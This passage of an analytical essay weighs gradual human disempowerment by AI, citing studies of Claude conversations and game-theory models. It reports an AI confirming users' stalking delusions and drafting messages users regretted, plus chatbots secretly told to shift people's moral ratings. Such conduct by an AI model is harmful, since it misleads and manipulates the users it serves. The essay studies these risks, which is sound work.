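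Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users that intelligence agencies or relatives were stalking them. In others, people asked Claude what to write to a partner and sent its words unchanged. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. One user wrote of a message Claude had drafted, "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a user's moral judgment being distorted, though people seldom return to a chatbot to report such a change.

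These rates could be too low, because many users who came to harm would never have mentioned it in the same conversation. They could also be too high. A rate of 0.076% is only about 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations, and a model that wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce about 750 false cases. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that test is too loose to rule out such an error rate. The risk also varied a lot by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

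Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations with at least a moderate risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. They could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or only in which users leave ratings.

The study's user ratings bear most directly on Davidson's argument. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that carried a risk of disempowerment. Those who acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings than average, as Davidson would expect, but those who came to believe something false gave higher ones. So people can correct a harm they notice, but when they don't notice it, they may reward the product that caused it.

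Companies often train chatbots with a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used such a model to pick the best. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Ordinary training may therefore do little to reduce or worsen the problem.

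The study is good evidence that a helpful AI can harm a small share of its users while giving them what they ask for, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A person who lets Claude write their love letters does not thereby lose their vote or their job, and Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much individual disempowerment. They suggest a possible link through work. If people who defer to AI outcompete those who don't, more of the economy's decisions will reflect the AI's judgment, but the conversations don't show that this has begun.

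### A race that everyone would rather avoid

Even people who see the danger may hand decisions to AI because their competitors do. Suppose two companies each choose whether to keep people in charge of important decisions or let AI make them. The AI is faster, so if only one company hands over its decisions, it takes business from the other. If both do, neither gains an advantage, and both lose some control they valued. The table shows how good each outcome is for a company, on an invented scale where higher is better.

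| | The rival keeps people in charge | The rival hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The company keeps people in charge** | 3 for the company, 3 for the rival | 1 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| **The company hands over to AI** | 4 for the company, 1 for the rival | 2 for the company, 2 for the rival |

If the rival keeps people in charge, the company gets 4 by handing control to AI and 3 by not doing so. If the rival hands over control, the company gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding out. Whatever the other does, each company does better by handing over control, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Faithful AI doesn't remove it, because each system is already doing what its company asked.

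Davidson replied that governments and companies would face this choice again and again, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company keeps people in charge until the other hands over, and then hands over for good. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Cooperation is stable if

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 4 + 2w / (1 − w)

The left side is a company's expected payoff from cooperating for as long as the game lasts. The right side is its expected payoff from getting 4 in one round and 2 in each later round. The condition holds if w is at least 50%.

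But each company also has to see what the other is doing. If a company can hide its handover for one extra round, it collects 4 twice before the rival responds, so w must be at least 71%. OpenAI described this difficulty when it said it was making "consequential safety decisions without knowing" whether other companies had comparable standards. A large enough early lead would also end the game by bankrupting the rival, which then couldn't retaliate.

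Davidson thought the main players could cooperate because only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and AI can help check that everyone keeps an agreement. A co-author of the disempowerment paper replied that the parties would still have to bargain over how to share the benefits of cooperation, with no obviously fair answer. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, which would put pressure on the rest. When Davidson tried to describe the most plausible version of the danger, he imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller companies adapting AI for particular customers. That many players would find it much harder to cooperate.

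Delegation can also help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews an experiment in which groups had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups did significantly better when members chose or programmed artificial agents to play for them. The review also covers a modelling study in which artificial delegates stood in for people who did not vote. The results were close to those of a full turnout, and minorities got what they wanted more often. Neither study included rivals who could drive each other out of business by delegating more, so the studies show that the race is not inevitable, but not that people would avoid it.

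The dilemma also disappears if both sides prefer the outcome in which both hand decisions over to AI. Davidson thought that refusing to let faithful, more competent AI make decisions could be a grave mistake, and compared such a refusal to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. If mutual handover were worth 5 to each company instead of 2, nobody would need to prevent it. Its value depends largely on whether people could take back control. An investor can dismiss a fund manager, but a country that has let AI run its power grid for forty years may have nobody left who knows how to run it.

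### Power that arrives before wisdom

Dai was more worried about what AI would do to people's values. His short post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* starts with a known weakness of machine learning. A system that recognises animals in ordinary photographs can fail badly on pictures unlike those it was trained on, and someone can make it mistake one animal for another by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Dai saw no reason to think human values are free of similar faults. People formed their moral views in a world where they had limited power and changes came slowly. AI that was trying to help could give them so much power so quickly that those views no longer applied or gave almost random answers.

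He also suggested less dramatic ways this could happen. An AI looking for what people like best might find something they can't resist but would not want on reflection, as is the case for some people with video games. Or someone might ask an AI for help with a moral question and get a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

The other neglected problem Dai raised was that people might deliberately use AI to change one another's values. He thought attackers would have an advantage because they could easily check whether they had succeeded, for instance by seeing whether the target now behaved in ways that benefited them, while a defender would have to work out the target's real values. That danger requires someone with selfish aims, so it falls outside the strict form of the conditional claim.

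Ngo was not persuaded that people resemble image classifiers. He wrote that people are much smarter than the systems in which researchers had found these faults, and that there are many people, who keep each other in check. He also asked how, in practice, his values would fail to keep up if someone made him absolute ruler of a virtual universe.

Another commenter answered by asking Ngo to imagine having unlimited power but no time to resolve a conflict between his moral intuitions. The commenter said he might then do something terrible that he could not undo. Ngo replied that he could either violate his own values or find that they no longer applied, but not both, and asked which was supposed to happen. He also couldn't tell whether Dai feared that the wrong people would be in charge or that nobody would choose well. He would describe the first problem as power magnifying leaders' faults.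 But he wasn't sure it would, because great power also gives people many more acceptable options, and he didn't think it would be easy to cause a moral catastrophe by accident.

A fairly good answer to Ngo's objection about standards is that people often regret decisions that fitted their values at the time, and the harm can be measured against what they would have concluded after more thought. Suppose AI makes it possible, within a few years, to send machines that copy themselves to settle other stars. A well-meaning government might launch them with instructions that seemed obviously right, and nobody could call them back after changing their mind. This is the kind of concrete case Ngo was asking for, but it depends on technology that may never exist, and the government could wait before launching.

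His point that people check one another is stronger, though it assumes that they make different mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a moral question and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they decide independently, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than 1 in 10,000. If they all follow the advice of one AI model that is right 70% of the time, that chance is 30%. A few companies supply most of the chatbots people use, so the chatbots' errors may be more alike than those of a hundred friends and priests.

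Ngo accepted more of what Dai wrote about deliberate attempts to "corrupt human values". He noted that the phrase could be replaced with "manipulate people", which made the problem much like existing ones. He still thought it would take much more work to make a plausible case that this threatened humanity's existence, and he doubted that anyone could easily check another person's values.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed half of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and the other half with one that kept to neutral subjects. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell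 from 7.5 to 7.1, and two weeks later it was 7.0. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings of the other half barely changed.

The chatbot argued for leniency whenever a rating was high and for strictness whenever it was low. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, even without persuasion. The comparison scenarios averaged 5.4, close to the middle of the scale, so they would not have shown this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the strict condition included only 26 people and needs repeating with more. Because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, Teng and colleagues also inferred that participants had not noticed the persuasion, but this evidence is indirect.

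A company or a government could give a chatbot the same kind of instructions, so the experiment bears mainly on deliberate manipulation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to accidental manipulation. In this preregistered experiment, 200 people in the United States considered a dilemma in which their values conflicted. Some discussed it with a language model whose instructions named no values and told it not to promote any or recommend a decision. The rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations, with no chance to reply. Although nobody had intended it, talking with the model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards "personal focus", which covers values such as independence and achievement.

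A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it, such as whether to take in an elderly parent. But a brief change in emphasis is very far from humanity losing its moral bearings. These experiments make Dai's mechanism more credible but provide little evidence of how large its effect is.

How dangerous obedient AI is also depends on how people measure danger. If they count deaths, nuclear weapons are plainly worse, because corrupted values in a peaceful world kill nobody. Dai instead counted how much of the future would be wasted by the standards of people like him. On that measure, a quiet mistake that lasted for millions of years could be worse than a war from which humanity recovered. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that such standards should bind future generations, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

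### Acting once the problem is apparent

Ngo demanded strong support partly because he expected people to act once a problem became apparent. Davidson made the same point about gradual disempowerment. A coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but a slow loss of influence would give people years to study it, with powerful AI to help them. He concluded that much of the work on it could wait.

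In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) adds that people would resist. He studies two scenarios of gradual catastrophe, including the one by Kulveit and his co-authors, and objects that both include only feedback that makes matters worse. Both leave out protest, political conflict and refusal to use a technology, which have often changed the course of inventions. He expects serious upheaval before AI becomes all-powerful, because people will react to what they think is coming.

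This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline into helplessness. But Jedlička predicts violent conflict over AI, which could also be a disaster. Resistance also works best while people still have something to withhold, and according to the disempowerment argument, they will have less and less. Suppose people notice the trend when their influence has fallen to 60% of its present level, and can reverse it only while their influence is above 50%. They have five years to act if it falls by two percentage points a year, but only one if it falls by ten.

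Institutions usually need a long time to make a technology safe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. The industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of roughly 100, even though airlines, passengers and governments all wanted safe flights and every crash was obvious.

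By May 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic had made Dai more pessimistic and Ngo slightly more optimistic, and later events supported both of them. Britain authorised a vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, which was far faster than for any earlier vaccine. But the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, and its members did not adopt an agreement on handling future pandemics until May 2025. People acted quickly and inventively once the danger was visible, but too late for millions. With this record, humanity can survive a danger that allows recovery after a bad first year, but may not survive one that becomes permanent within a year.

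Dai then argued that a poor response is no reason to neglect AI in particular. As a first approximation, he supposed that society reduces every risk by about the same proportion:

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − share that society removes)

If AI starts with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered pathogens with a 4% chance, and society's response removes three quarters of each risk, the remaining risks are 2.5% and 1%. AI is still the larger risk, so anyone who would have worked on it before considering that response should still do so afterwards.

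This is a sound reply to someone who thinks the risk from AI will resolve itself while other risks won't, but only if society removes similar shares of each risk. If it removed 95% of the risk from AI and 75% of the risk from pathogens, the risk from AI would fall to 0.5%, below that from pathogens. The formula also shows how easily a comparison with nuclear weapons can go wrong. Estimates of nuclear risk describe what remains after decades of treaties, hotlines and inspections. Comparing that with the risk from AI before anyone has responded makes AI look worse than it is.

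### The ozone layer

The repair of the ozone layer shows how large the share can be. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined it, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

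The response to chlorofluorocarbons strongly supports Ngo's point that people act once a problem is apparent. But the same governments have done much less about carbon dioxide, which counts against Dai's assumption of a constant share. A few companies made most of the chlorofluorocarbons and could sell substitutes, whereas almost the whole economy burned fossil fuels. AI that does useful work throughout the economy looks more like fossil fuels in this respect.

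The timing is less encouraging. Governments took 13 years to get from the warning to the treaty, and the ozone layer will take about 80 years after the treaty to recover. They could tolerate this slow pace because ozone loss did not make them less able to negotiate, whereas a loss of human influence would weaken the people who had to reverse it.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models two months after the Hugging Face breach. It thereby accepted the position of the company in the payoff table that holds out alone. This is evidence for Ngo's expectation, because a company gave up something valuable within months of a visible problem.

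The pause is also the sort of partial response that Dai expected. It came after harm to an outside company, and it was one company's choice, which no rule required its rivals to follow. In November OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same. A voluntary promise binds a company only as long as the company is willing to accept the disadvantage of keeping it, and the prisoner's dilemma gives it a reason not to.

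OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, its preferred measure of their capability, had changed over time, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive. If other companies did the same, cooperation would be easier because each could see sooner when a rival was pulling ahead, leaving less time for anyone to cheat unnoticed.

But the problem OpenAI could see was disobedience. A break-in has a date and a victim, and engineers can look for its cause. If obedient AI slowly took over the work that gives people their influence, there might be no such event to respond to, and most of the figures governments watch, such as income and growth, could be rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, though nobody yet publishes such a score for any country. The paper says that scoring influence involves moral judgments about which kinds matter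 and whose interests count.
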